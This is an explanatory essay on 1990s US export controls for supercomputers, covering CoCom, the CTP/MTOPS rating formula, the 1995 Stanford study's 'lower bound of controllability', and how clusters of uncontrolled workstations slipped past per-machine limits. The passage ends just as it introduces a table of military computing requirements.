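# 1990s studies of which computers could be export-controlled, and the problem of clusters built from uncontrolled parts

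## How the United States controlled computer exports before 1995

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, American companies needed the US government's permission to sell powerful computers to communist countries. The government wanted to keep military rivals, above all the Soviet Union and its allies, from using Western machines to design weapons and break codes. From 1991, computers rated at or above a single performance threshold counted as supercomputers and fell under the strictest rules, which set special licensing and security conditions. Computers improved so quickly that the threshold soon went out of date, and in the mid-1990s the government paid for studies to find a level above which control could still work. In the same years researchers began joining ordinary PCs into clusters, and none of the parts needed a licence. This made it unclear whether a limit on each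 machine restricted what a buyer could assemble. The same question now applies to US rules on chips for artificial intelligence, which also set limits chip by chip.

### What the controls were for

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. Its members kept common lists of goods that they would not sell to the Eastern bloc, and according to the Heritage Foundation an item went on the lists only by unanimous agreement. CoCom was based in Paris and had fifteen members at the start of 1985 (the United States, Japan and thirteen NATO countries) and later seventeen. Each member government handled its own licensing. In the United States, this was the job of the Commerce Department, which until the mid-1980s controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country.

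How strictly the United States controlled computer exports depended on the politics at the time. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study discussed in later sections, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) recall that the Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several large sales in response to Soviet human rights policy and the invasion of Afghanistan.

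The stated military reasons changed less. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (June 1991) named nuclear weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush's *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (March 1992) instead named cryptology, strategic defense and submarine warfare. All of these involve very large amounts of arithmetic. Code-breakers test enormous numbers of possibilities, and submarine hunters have to pick out a faint sound from the noise of the ocean. Weapons designers can simulate a nuclear explosion instead of setting one off, and *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) explains that this use worried nonproliferation advocates most.

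*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, and that a useful simulation draws on data from real tests, which few countries have. A fast computer was therefore much more useful to a state that had already tested nuclear weapons and wanted better ones than to a state developing its first.

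For a long time the controls seem to have worked. Goodman and his co-authors know of few cases in which a country of concern covertly obtained and used a Western high-performance computer during the Cold War, though successful covert purchases are the least likely to leave a record. The machines' physical nature helped. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) classed supercomputers as "high-walls" products: big and heavy, built in tens or hundreds, traceable by serial number, and dependent on the maker for service over much of their lives. A buyer who diverted one to a weapons laboratory would therefore still need the manufacturer's engineers.

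### Personal computers leave the list

None of this was true of the personal computer. Apple introduced the first commercially successful one in 1977, IBM followed four years later, and soon manufacturers in many countries were making them by the million. Critics of the controls asked how the West could keep these machines out of Moscow when anyone could buy one in a department store and carry it there in a suitcase. According to the news report *U.S. Argues for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers*, defense officials conceded that some could be smuggled this way but held that this was no reason to allow large shipments. Their argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since a country that can smuggle ten machines may not be able to smuggle ten thousand.

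CoCom's members agreed in July 1984 to drop controls on the simplest computers, which was mostly a defeat for the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's version of the change took effect on 1 January 1985. According to Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.*, it covered computers with a data-processing rate below two million bits a second and a memory of no more than 1.15 million bits, or about 144 kilobytes. Governments dropped the controls because factories all over the world already made and sold such computers, not because anyone claimed they were harmless.

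Accounts differ on how far the release went. Goodman and his colleagues wrote ten years later that it made computers like the IBM PC-XT freely exportable. *Soviets Seeking To Buy Personal Computers From West* (Sanger, 1985) reported at the time that only the least sophisticated machines needed no licence, that basic IBM and Apple models still needed approval, which officials presumed they would give, and that the Macintosh and IBM's PC-AT stayed under stricter control. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New Export Rules for Computers* (1985) lists the Apple II among the machines that no longer needed a licence, and adds that the same rules made most high-level software harder to export. Within weeks, Soviet buyers were asking for thousands of machines, and one computer executive told Sanger that "it would be a waste of everyone's time to try to stop them."

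In August 1989 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on more personal and laptop computers, again because they were widely available and again over the Pentagon's objections, according to *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*. CoCom removed many more mass-market products from its list in June 1990.

The National Academies subpanel then tried to turn the principle into a test. It proposed to call a computer a commodity, and leave it uncontrolled, if it met six of eight conditions:

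- at least a million units made worldwide
- a price under $25,000
- at least two source countries outside CoCom
- several channels of sale
- other products that could do the same job
- a volume under one cubic metre
- no special qualifications needed to buy it
- no dependence on the maker for service

PCs built on Intel's 80286 chip passed easily. Graphics workstations did not, but they were too small and portable for the high-walls treatment, so the subpanel put them in a "middle ground" between the two. Workstations caused most of the trouble over the next few years. Seymour Goodman, who chaired the subpanel, later led the 1995 Stanford study.

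### From named machines to a number

Japanese companies began to sell competitive supercomputers in the early 1980s, and refusing an export from the United States had little effect if the customer could buy from Japan instead. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control these exports jointly. Johnston describes the arrangement as a set of informal guidelines that an interagency working group, headed by the Commerce Department, applied in negotiation with the manufacturers. Japan set up a similar system.

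For seven years the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers in the world, by name. A new model came under the controls once it exceeded 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (the arithmetic used in scientific calculation) per second. The Commerce Department published no regulation. It agreed with each manufacturer on the safeguards the customer would have to accept, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that logged the machine's activity, or limits on who could use it. Because outsiders couldn't read the terms, manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary. They also complained that the Japanese government was more lenient with its own companies.

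In 1988 Congress required a published definition. That December the Commerce Department proposed 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, which was then more than ten years old. In January 1990 it instead proposed three levels, 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, depending on the destination. Neither proposal became final. Meanwhile the 100-megaflop threshold stayed in use, and the National Academies subpanel reported that experts expected desktop computers to exceed it in 1991. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The subpanel wanted a threshold that moved with the technology, such as one that covered only a fixed percentage of the most powerful computers.

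In June 1991 the United States and Japan nevertheless agreed to define a supercomputer by a fixed rating of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CoCom had adopted the unit a year earlier. MTOPS ratings are roughly comparable to megaflops but also cover machines that do arithmetic other than floating-point. The safeguards now came in five grades, from none for trade between the two supplier countries to near-certain refusal for countries such as Iran. Each government had thirty days to review the other's licence applications.

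### Four kinds of machine

The rating depends on the computer's design, and four designs matter here. Vector supercomputers, the best known of which is the classic Cray, have a few very fast custom processors and equally fast memory. A single instruction makes a processor repeat an operation on a whole row of numbers, which suits the long, regular calculations of physics.

The other three rely on parallel processing, in which programmers break a problem into parts and many processors work on them at once. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the speed of such systems mainly to the number of processors rather than to exceptional power in each. In a symmetric multiprocessor, several processors share one memory, so each can read what another has just written. By the mid-1990s this was the usual design for high-end workstations and servers.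 A massively parallel machine may have hundreds or thousands of processors, each with its own memory, which exchange data over links the manufacturer designed for the purpose. A cluster also has many processors with separate memories, but they sit in separate computers that are joined by a network and could each work alone.

The links between processors are called the interconnect. Engineers describe it by bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and latency, the delay before the data arrives. How much these matter depends on the job. Someone testing a million possible keys to a code can divide them among the processors, which then work independently. In a weather forecast, each processor handles one patch of the map and needs the latest results from neighbouring patches at every time step. If the interconnect is slow, the processors spend much of their time waiting.

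### How the rating worked

The official measure of a computer's performance was composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, gives the full method for calculating CTP, which has three steps.

The calculation starts with the rate, R, of each "computing element", typically the arithmetic unit of a processor. For floating-point work, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds for one addition or one multiplication, whichever is faster. For whole-number arithmetic, the rule divides the result by three. A unit that can add and multiply in the same cycle counts as two elements.

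The second step adjusts for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers that the element handles:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

TP is the theoretical performance of one element. The word-length factor L is 1 at 64 bits and 2/3 at 32 bits, so an element working on shorter numbers gets a lower rating for the same speed.

In the third step the elements are put in order from fastest to slowest and added up, with a discount on every one after the first:

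CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

If the elements share memory, each coefficient C is 0.75, the value printed in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of a later edition of the control list. If they do not share memory, the coefficient starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.60 from the 33rd element, 0.45 from the 65th and 0.30 from the 257th. An element's coefficient falls further, in proportion, if its data channels carry less than 20 megabytes a second, but elements 2 to 12 are exempt from this reduction if each rates above 50 MTOPS.

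Take an invented processor that completes one 64-bit floating-point operation every hundredth of a microsecond. Its R is 100, its L is 1, and its rating is 100 MTOPS. Four of them sharing memory rate 100 + 3 × 75 = 325 MTOPS, well over the 1991 threshold. With 64 of them the rating depends heavily on the links:

| How the 64 processors are joined | Calculation | Rating (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared memory | 100 + 63 × 75 | 4,825 |
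| Separate memories, special links at 20 megabytes a second or more | 100 + 31 × 75 + 32 × 60 | 4,345 |
| Separate memories, special links at 5 megabytes a second | 100 + 11 × 75 + 20 × 18.75 + 32 × 15 | 1,780 |
| 64 separate computers on a local area network | no addition | 100 each |

The last row follows from a note in the rule. Exporters had to add up processors that shared memory or worked together through specially designed hardware, but were not to add up those connected by local area networks, wide area networks or any link implemented in software. The computers in a cluster on an office network were therefore rated separately, and the cluster itself had no rating. One of the rule's general licences, which let exporters ship without individual approval, was unavailable for goods that would raise a computer to supercomputer level, but only if the exporter knew they would do so.

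CTP stayed in use until 2006, when the Commerce Department replaced it. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) lists the growth of clusters built from mass-market parts among the reasons for the change.

### From 195 to 1,500, and the review of 1995

In 1990 the Commerce Department promised to review its definition of a supercomputer every year, but the threshold stayed at 195 MTOPS for more than two and a half years. By 1993 workstation makers were selling machines that legally counted as supercomputers. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation company Silicon Graphics early that year, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because her company was now building machines above it.

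In September 1993 an interdepartmental committee on trade promotion proposed raising the control threshold to 2,000 MTOPS. The change needed Japan's consent, and talks in the last months of the year produced a compromise of 1,500, which took effect on 24 February 1994. Johnston writes that the administration moved to 2,000 in 1993, but the published rule gives 1,500 and describes 2,000 as a level the United States was still seeking. It would have taken twenty of the hypothetical processors described above, sharing memory, to exceed the new threshold, compared with three for the old one.

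The supercomputer threshold was the highest of several performance limits. Under the same rule, exporters could send computers of up to 260 MTOPS to most countries without an individual licence, and up to 500 or 1,000 MTOPS to many of them. China was not eligible for the 500 or 1,000 MTOPS limits.

CoCom ended in 1994. In February 1995, when the new threshold was barely a year old, the Clinton administration opened another review. The arrangement with Japan was due for discussion later that year. An interagency group chaired by the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, ordered a study of whether the arrangement still worked and how to change it if it did not. The Commerce and Defense Departments jointly commissioned the study from Stanford. According to GAO, they asked which high-performance computers selected countries could already get and what those countries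 could do with them in military programs. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had about three months, from late April to late July, to answer.

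## Market analysis: the Stanford study's lower bound of controllability

The Commerce Department paid for the Stanford study, with further support from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, and the authors' universities. Seymour Goodman was a professor of information systems at the University of Arizona with a fellowship at Stanford. Peter Wolcott, of the University of Nebraska, had written his doctoral thesis on Soviet high-performance computing, and Grey Burkhart ran a consulting engineering firm in Virginia. In three months, they interviewed people who ran demanding military programs, worked through Defense Department data on about 700 uses of high-performance computers, questioned manufacturers, and read the trade and scientific press. They checked the most important figures against original sources but had no time for second visits and expected some errors to remain.

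Much of the Stanford study's information about the market came from the companies that sold the machines, among them Cray Research, Silicon Graphics, Digital Equipment, IBM, Intel and Sun. These companies knew better than anyone else how many computers customers had bought and through which dealers. But they also stood to gain from a higher threshold, so their accounts of how hard it was to track customers deserve some caution.

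### Three premises and a range

Before looking for a number, the authors set out what would have to be true for any number to make sense. They called these conditions the basic premises:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers. Without them, nobody can solve the problems, or can solve them only in a severely degraded form.
- Some countries of national security concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such problems.
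- High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

Controls have no purpose if there are no important problems, or no countries able to pursue them. A country that can't manufacture an advanced fighter aircraft gains little from a computer that can design one. If the machines have no features that allow control, the policy may still be desirable but it won't work. Goodman and colleagues also stated some assumptions behind the list: that speed is a computer's most important property, that a single rating such as CTP measures it well enough, and that the countries in question have no supplier outside the controls.

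According to the Stanford study, a strong case could be made that these premises held during the Cold War. To test whether they still held in 1995, the study derives a range of possible thresholds from them. The bottom of the range, the lower bound of controllability, is the performance of the most powerful computers whose spread governments and manufacturers cannot stop at a tolerable cost. It is set by either the best uncontrollable Western machine or the best machine that countries of concern already have or can build, whichever is more powerful. The upper bound depends on how much computing military work needs, which the next section covers.

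A threshold below the lower bound fails because buyers can get around it cheaply. The Stanford study argued that such a threshold also does harm, because companies and officials spend time and money on a rule that achieves nothing, and people then take other controls less seriously. If the lower bound ever reached the performance of the fastest computers on the market, no threshold would be valid. The study said this could happen if the industry turned from powerful individual machines, built with proprietary technology, to uncontrollable building blocks that customers could combine.

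### An earlier attempt, with Russian colleagues

Goodman, Wolcott and three Russian specialists, one of whom headed computational mathematics at the nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, had already studied what could be controlled. In *High-Performance Computing*, a paper written for a US-Russian meeting in December 1992 and published in 1994, Goodman, Levin and colleagues examined how easily an outsider could assemble a fast computer. They looked at three kinds of system that seemed the hardest to keep from a determined builder.

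Intel's parallel machines used its ordinary i860 microprocessors and standard memory chips and disks. But the chips that passed messages between processors were special, and so was the system software. The hardware was close to useless without that software, on which Intel had spent hundreds of person-years.

Transputers, a British line of microprocessors with communication links built into the chip, were harder to control. Over a million existed, about two dozen companies built complete systems from them, and a buyer could connect several hundred without much trouble. The only sure way to prevent this would have been to disable the links.

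The remaining system was a cluster of IBM RS/6000 workstations. IBM advertised that one such cluster had taken over the work of a Cray X-MP supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Nearly 100,000 of the workstations were in use worldwide, and some of the software for clustering them was in the public domain.

Goodman, Levin and colleagues concluded that governments could not easily control off-the-shelf chips, hundreds of which would fit in a suitcase. They still saw good targets for control in custom components, the technology for making them and, above all, the source code of system software, which companies guarded closely. They recommended that governments significantly reduce controls on any technology once its makers had sold 100,000 units, unless there were compelling reasons not to.

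The 1995 study still used the number of units sold as a criterion but set the threshold far lower. It treated machines that had sold only a few thousand units as uncontrollable, because the workstation industry had changed.

### The workstation makers turn to parallel machines

Silicon Graphics released the first workstation with several processors in 1988. Sun Microsystems followed in June 1992, and by 1995 every workstation maker sold such models. Most were symmetric multiprocessors. Goodman and colleagues found that the performance of these machines had grown about a hundredfold in three years, partly because each processor was faster and partly because each machine had more processors.

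The buyers were mostly businesses. A bank or retailer could use a symmetric multiprocessor in place of a mainframe, often for less money, and could add processors later without changing its programs. Massively parallel machines needed much more expertise. One industry analyst estimated that the shared-memory design was the better choice in 90 percent of commercial installations. These customers wanted small machines that were easy to expand and ran for years with little help from the manufacturer, and each of those qualities made the machines harder to control.

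| Class of computer | Market in the mid-1990s | Controllable, according to the 1995 study? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | $75 billion; millions of units a year from dozens of makers | No |
| Low- and mid-range workstations | $30 billion; sold largely through dealers | No |
| Symmetric multiprocessors | $2.5 billion in 1994, counting other parallel machines; the segment was growing by over 40 percent a year | Not after about two years on the market |
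| Largest vector and massively parallel machines | Units or tens of units of each model, often at more than $10 million | Yes |

This growth also meant that Western computers, rather than Russian ones, would set the lower bound. For decades Soviet engineers had made up for slow chips by using many of them at once. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, their most powerful machine in series production, had ten processors and reached 94 megaflops. Once Western companies also built parallel machines, with much faster chips, that approach no longer gave an advantage. The Russian industry had also run out of paying customers. Production of the later MKP stopped after four units, and by 1995 the head of the Elbrus program was doing research in Moscow under contract to Sun.

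Chinese and Indian engineers also relied on Western microprocessors. They tended to get technical details from the chip makers later than American companies did, and Goodman and colleagues expected them to stay months or years behind. The most powerful computers a foreign buyer could get were therefore now likely to be Western.

### What makes a computer hard to control

Under the study's working definition, a computer was controllable if authorities and vendors could regulate its export and use with a tolerable amount of time, effort and money. The study acknowledged that people would disagree about what is tolerable, and that control is a matter of degree. It named six properties that affect how well anyone can keep track of a machine.

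Physical size is the simplest factor in whether a computer can be export-controlled. A large computer may need liquid cooling, a special power supply and a room built for it. A computer that fits beside a desk needs none of these, so it is easier to move to another building or country.

The age of a model matters because owners replace computers quickly. One maker of high-end machines said that customers retired half of its systems within four years and nearly all within eight to ten. When a manufacturer releases a successor after a year or two, a large second-hand market for the older model develops two to three years after its launch, and by then the manufacturer may not know who owns a given machine.

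Scalability means how far and how easily an owner can increase a computer's power. Manufacturers relied on their service engineers, who installed and upgraded the equipment, to notice what customers were doing. An owner who can do the upgrade alone can turn an unrestricted machine into a restricted one without the manufacturer knowing.

A company can easily track a dozen machines in the field, but it cannot track tens of thousands. Companies asked for the Stanford study when tracking becomes difficult gave answers ranging from about 200 machines to several thousand.

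Dealer networks made the problem worse. Companies such as Cray usually sold their largest machines directly to the user, but Digital Equipment sold all its models through resellers, systems integrators and dealers, and dealt directly only with large corporate accounts. When a machine passed through these intermediaries, no single company could follow it from the factory to its final user.

Finally, the price of the smallest version limits how many customers a machine can have. In 1995, many university and company departments could approve purchases under $500,000 themselves. A machine with an entry price of $100,000 to $200,000 had a still larger market.

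These properties reinforce one another. A low entry price brings more customers, a company with many customers needs dealers, and customers who buy from dealers have little contact with the manufacturer. But Goodman and colleagues set no exact cut-off for any of the six properties, so much of the analysis depended on their judgment, which GAO later criticised.

### The Challenge and the CS6400

The most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995 were two symmetric multiprocessors: the Challenge series from Silicon Graphics, which took up to 36 processors, and the CS6400 from Cray Research, which took up to 64. Most owners of such machines had between 4 and 16 processors installed and could add more as needed. On a typical model, the owner had to switch the machine off, install new processor boards and restart it, but the CS6400 could take new boards while running.

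In March 1994, a Power Challenge, a related Silicon Graphics model, cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of eighteen. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a buyer could get an entry-level machine below the control threshold and that the main obstacle to expanding it was money.

The official rating formula counts each shared-memory processor after the first at 75 percent. If a machine with 36 identical processors rates 4,200 MTOPS, each processor alone rates about 154 MTOPS, and the same cabinet with only two of them rates about 270. The two-processor version could be exported at far below the 1,500 MTOPS threshold and later, with more boards, reach almost three times that threshold.

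Several thousand Challenge cabinets were already in use, and Silicon Graphics sold them through a sizable network of other companies. Even so, both manufacturers were confident that they knew where nearly all their cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one contained.

The case for calling these machines uncontrollable is therefore weaker than the case for PCs, whose makers did not know where they were. An inspector who knew the address of a Challenge could, at least in principle, go there and count the boards. The government could also treat every cabinet as if it were full, but thousands of small business computers would then need licences. Manufacturers would, however, lose track of machines as owners resold them, and the Stanford study predicted that the number in use would grow from thousands to tens of thousands.

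### From two machines to a number

Even an easily expanded computer can be controlled when it first ships, because there are few of them, the manufacturer knows the buyers and there is no second-hand market. Goodman and colleagues assumed that it becomes uncontrollable at the end of its product cycle, about two years after the first shipment. They therefore set the lower bound for any year at the performance of the best symmetric multiprocessors introduced two years earlier.

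The Stanford study put the lower bound of controllability at roughly 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. Its summary gives rounded figures of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995 and about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, with a forecast of more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. Even the lowest of these figures was more than two and a half times the threshold then in force.

The study's forecast for 1997 deserves more confidence than its forecast for the end of the decade. Because of the two-year lag, the 1997 bound depended on machines that companies were introducing in 1995, so it could be drawn largely from current product information. The later forecast required guesses about machines that did not yet exist. The study warned that few detailed projections would stay accurate for much more than a year, and recommended a new review at least every twelve months. Updating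 the lower bound would take few resources, since it required little more than product literature, trade journals and sales estimates.

The bound also depends heavily on the lag. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years, and the study accepted that some models might become uncontrollable after only one. If all the yearly figures are moved a year earlier, the bound is 4,800 MTOPS in 1995 and 7,600 in 1996. The study drew a milder conclusion, that with a one-year lag, thresholds between 5,000 and 7,000 would become increasingly obsolete during 1996, but a threshold of 7,000 would probably last into early 1997. That fits the study's yearly figures only if the faster machines became uncontrollable late in 1996.

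Later accounts did not always distinguish the study's 1995 result from its forecast. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), a GAO official told senators that, according to the Stanford study, it would be too expensive to control computers below 7,000 MTOPS. The study had put that limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for 1995 and forecast that it would be above 7,000 a year or two later.

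Goodman and colleagues also plotted the performance of all these machines over time on one chart, including Western, Russian, Chinese and Indian models. The lines crossed so often that they called the result a "spaghetti mix", and they advised against setting a threshold inside it. A machine just below such a threshold would not be fundamentally different from one just above it, and its owner could often raise it above the threshold by adding a board. The CTP rating was also too imprecise for fine distinctions, since better software could make up for a difference of tens of percent.

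Some computers above the lower bound could still be controlled. In June 1995 the Top500 list, a ranking of the most powerful computers installed in the world, contained at least 250 systems that rated above the bound. Such large configurations needed specialised technology, a great deal of help from the manufacturer, or both. The Stanford study concluded that control would remain possible for at least two more years, but called it "all but inevitable" that some adversary would one day use an American-made computer against American citizens or property.

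### Why clusters did not set the bound

All these figures are for single computers. By 1995 many laboratories were also running clusters of workstations, often to use machines that stood idle at night and at weekends. Gordon Bell, a former head of research and development at Digital Equipment, had forecast in *Ultracomputers* (1992) that by 1995 fast workstations on local networks would help to create "commodity supercomputing". The US-Russian paper had quoted him to support the view that clusters would become a common route to high performance.

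Goodman and colleagues were confident that clusters could not be controlled. They reasoned that a group of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable part. A typical cluster consisted of ordinary workstations, an ordinary network and PVM, a program that divided the work among the machines and that anyone could download for free. None of these was easy to control. Many people therefore argued that the export-control threshold should be no lower than the performance a cluster could reach.

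The authors disagreed, because they thought a cluster was worth less than a single machine with the same total speed. The networks between workstations carried a tenth to a hundredth as much data as the links inside an integrated parallel machine, and their delays were longer by a similar factor. Clusters therefore did badly at weather prediction and at solving large systems of linked equations, but well at jobs that divide into independent parts, such as ray tracing, which produces realistic images by following individual rays of light.

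Their best evidence was a set of results that Timothy Mattson, of Intel's supercomputer division, had collected that summer. Clusters of workstations from the early 1990s beat a single processor of a Cray C90 at ray tracing, simulating molecules and processing seismic signals. In most cases, adding workstations sped up the work reasonably well until there were eight to twelve, and few programs gained much from more. The results call for some caution because Intel sold integrated parallel machines that competed with clusters, but Mattson reported the clusters' successes as well as their failures.

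Another group of researchers had simulated a cluster of 256 workstations running a model of air pollution over Los Angeles. In the simulation, the cluster outperformed both a 16-processor Cray C90 and a 256-processor Intel Paragon, but only with a fast network, a parallel file system and message-passing software much more efficient than PVM. The result suggested that the limits Mattson had found came from the networks and software of the time, both of which were improving.

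Goodman and colleagues based their main argument on a difference between symmetric multiprocessors and clusters. A multiprocessor can do almost anything that a cluster of the same theoretical speed can, but many jobs that run well on the multiprocessor run badly on the cluster. If multiprocessors of 4,200 MTOPS cannot be controlled, releasing clusters of 4,200 MTOPS does not weaken controls any further. But if the government raised the threshold to 10,000 MTOPS because somebody could build a cluster with that total, it would also release single machines of 10,000 MTOPS, which could do work that no cluster could. Goodman and colleagues therefore based the lower bound on shared-memory machines. Clusters also still had no official rating. An advisory committee of the Commerce Department had proposed a calculation that assumed 75 percent efficiency, which Goodman and colleagues considered far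 too optimistic for most problems.

The argument is a sound reason not to release powerful single machines, but it is less convincing as a way to find the lower bound, which is supposed to measure how much computing power a buyer can get despite the controls. The study acknowledged that nobody could keep clusters from such a buyer. It left them out because they are less useful for some jobs, but usefulness bears on a separate question, which is what military problems need high-performance computers. For a job that divides easily among many machines, the true lower bound was the combined power of as many machines as the buyer could afford to connect.

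The Stanford study estimated that about two-thirds of the military research and development programs it examined could run at some level of adequacy on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. According to the study, code-breaking was so well suited to clusters that it could no longer justify any control threshold. The single-machine bound was reasonably accurate for the remaining third and for computers aboard aircraft and ships, which had no room or power for a stack of workstations.

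In 1995 the omission probably made little difference to the lower bound. The Alpha workstations that the study lists aboard one American surveillance aircraft were rated at 172 MTOPS each. Sixteen of them add up to 2,752 MTOPS before losses, or about 2,060 at the committee's 75 percent, both well below the 4,200 MTOPS of the best multiprocessors. Faster workstations or a cluster of multiprocessors would raise these totals, but for most programs the gains from adding machines stopped at about a dozen. Once larger clusters worked well, a bound based on single machines would fall increasingly far below what a buyer could put together.

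The Stanford study anticipated the problem of clusters, noting that the distinction between a network of computers and an integrated parallel machine was becoming blurred. It acknowledged that it had considered clusters "only minimally" and called for a separate study of networked systems. It also proposed a different way of deciding what to control. The government would keep a list of the military applications it most wanted to deny to others, and remove each one that people could run on uncontrollable equipment at comparable cost. A very demanding application might come off the list early because it divided well among separate computers, while a smaller one that needed fast links or a compact machine might stay on.

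Cray Research had argued in 1994 that the labour and software needed to make a cluster work would cost far more than a Cray with the same raw power. Goodman and colleagues took these costs seriously, since a control that forces an adversary into a slow and uncertain project has some effect. Cray's comparison was right for a laboratory that could choose between the two, but a weapons institute that could not legally buy a Cray had to compare the cluster with having no such machine.

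### The 1998 follow-up

Three years later, Goodman and Wolcott wrote *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) with Patrick Homer. It kept the same premises and method, and again looked for a range of workable thresholds. They found that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become difficult to name an extremely important application that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively and that would suffer severely without a level of computing that governments could still control.

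When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the new study in May 1998, it said the 1995 forecasts had proved correct. But it described them as a prediction that computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The actual forecast for 1997 was more than three times as high, so the announcement does little to show whether that forecast was accurate.

The new study also changed which factors it emphasized in deciding whether a computer is controllable. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, these now included how much a machine depends on vendor support, how varied computer designs have become and how far an owner can expand the system. Even a fairly small computer remains controllable if it needs the manufacturer's engineers, but one that owners can expand by themselves may not be.

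GAO reported that the 1998 study also discussed a licensing change that would affect the Challenge and the CS6400. Officials would judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach instead of the number of processors it had when exported. In the example above, the two-processor cabinet would count as a 4,200-MTOPS machine from the start. Owners could still add boards without telling anyone, but doing so would no longer raise the machine's performance above the level officials had reviewed.

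There is no similar rule for clusters, because they have no fixed number of slots to fill and the owner can always connect another computer. By 1998 clusters had also become more central to the analysis. The Bureau of Export Administration listed four key findings on technology from the study: faster microprocessors, better interconnects, more open designs, and the ability to network smaller systems to solve large problems. It said that all four made export controls harder to maintain.

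## Surveys of users: how much computing military work needed

Other countries can get computers below the lower bound despite export controls. To choose a threshold above that bound, officials also need to know which military applications the more powerful computers make possible. An application here is a job, such as designing a stealth aircraft or forecasting the weather for a fleet, and may involve many programs. Goodman and colleagues looked for the least demanding military applications that needed more computing than a buyer could get despite the controls. The performance those applications needed was the upper bound. A threshold above it would allow the export of computers that the controls were meant to deny.

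A cautious government could set the threshold at the lower bound and control every computer it could. Or it could raise the threshold to just below the performance needed for the first important application, on the grounds that the computers in between did nothing it wanted to prevent. The effect of a higher threshold depended on how much performance each application needed. If many of them needed about the same amount, moving the threshold from just below that level to just above it would allow the export of computers that could run many more applications. Goodman and his co-authors set out to find groups of applications with similar performance needs.

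### The smallest machine that would do the job

An application's minimum requirement is the lowest computer performance at which it can be carried out usefully. This often depends on how soon users need the result. A slow computer may eventually find the key to a coded message, but by then the message may be worthless. A missile-detection system must produce its answer in seconds or less. Aircraft designers can wait longer, but they prefer results overnight because they try fewer designs when each result takes a week.

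To find these minimums, Goodman and colleagues asked people who did the work to name the smallest computer they could manage with, then looked up its rating in MTOPS. Interviewees found the question strange. The current computer nearly always seems barely good enough to a program manager or an engineer, and few had thought about how they would manage with less. The researchers accepted that some answers were subjective, and they had time to interview only a small fraction of the relevant teams.

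For the rest, the authors relied on the database of about 700 applications that the Defense Department's High-Performance Computer Modernization Office had compiled to plan its purchases. It recorded the computers that programs had and expected to need, but not the ones they could have managed with. Most of the speeds were in megaflops, so the authors had to look up or estimate the MTOPS ratings.

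Such data are more useful for small applications than for large ones. A program's minimum requirement cannot be higher than the rating of the computer it already runs on, but it could be almost anything below that, which leaves a wide range if the computer is large. The main finding from the database was that most of the programs needed much less than the lower bound, and many needed less than the export threshold then in force. This finding is more reliable than one about large applications would be. Military budgets were shrinking, and the department kept old computers longer and moved work to networks of workstations.

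Minimum requirements also fall over time. As programmers improve their methods and the system software, the same problem takes fewer operations and less memory. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, the American communications network in the region could not handle the traffic. By the time the ground attack began, software changes alone had made it work efficiently.

The computing power needed to solve a problem of fixed size never rises, but engineers with a faster computer usually choose a bigger problem, with a finer grid or shorter time steps. American laboratories could therefore want more computing power every year while their old problems became easier for everyone else to solve.

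### The F-22 and other aircraft

The designers of the F-22 fighter used a more powerful computer than they probably needed. The aircraft had to be manoeuvrable and also hard for many kinds of radar to detect, so they calculated the airflow and the radar reflections together. They used a Cray Y-MP/2, rated at 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues thought that an IBM mainframe of 189 MTOPS could probably have done the work, but that the Cray was more economical because long computer runs leave expensive engineers and facilities idle.

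The study is inconsistent on this point, because it also states that less capable equipment could not have processed the F-22's detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. Even if the Cray was the smallest adequate machine, the requirement was under 1,000 MTOPS, less than a quarter of the 4,200 MTOPS rating of the best uncontrollable computers of 1995. A foreign design bureau could therefore buy enough computing power to do the F-22's calculations, whatever the export-control threshold.

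The gap was much wider for the F-117A, an earlier stealth aircraft. The study lists the computer used as an IBM 3090 of 189 MTOPS, but senior computational scientists at Lockheed, the aircraft's manufacturer, estimated that a VAX minicomputer of 0.8 MTOPS would just have met their needs. The study dates the design to 1978–1980, and IBM did not announce the 3090 until 1985, so at least one of these details must be wrong. Much of this evidence came from people's recollections, and similar errors are likely elsewhere.

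The table gives some of the study's estimates.

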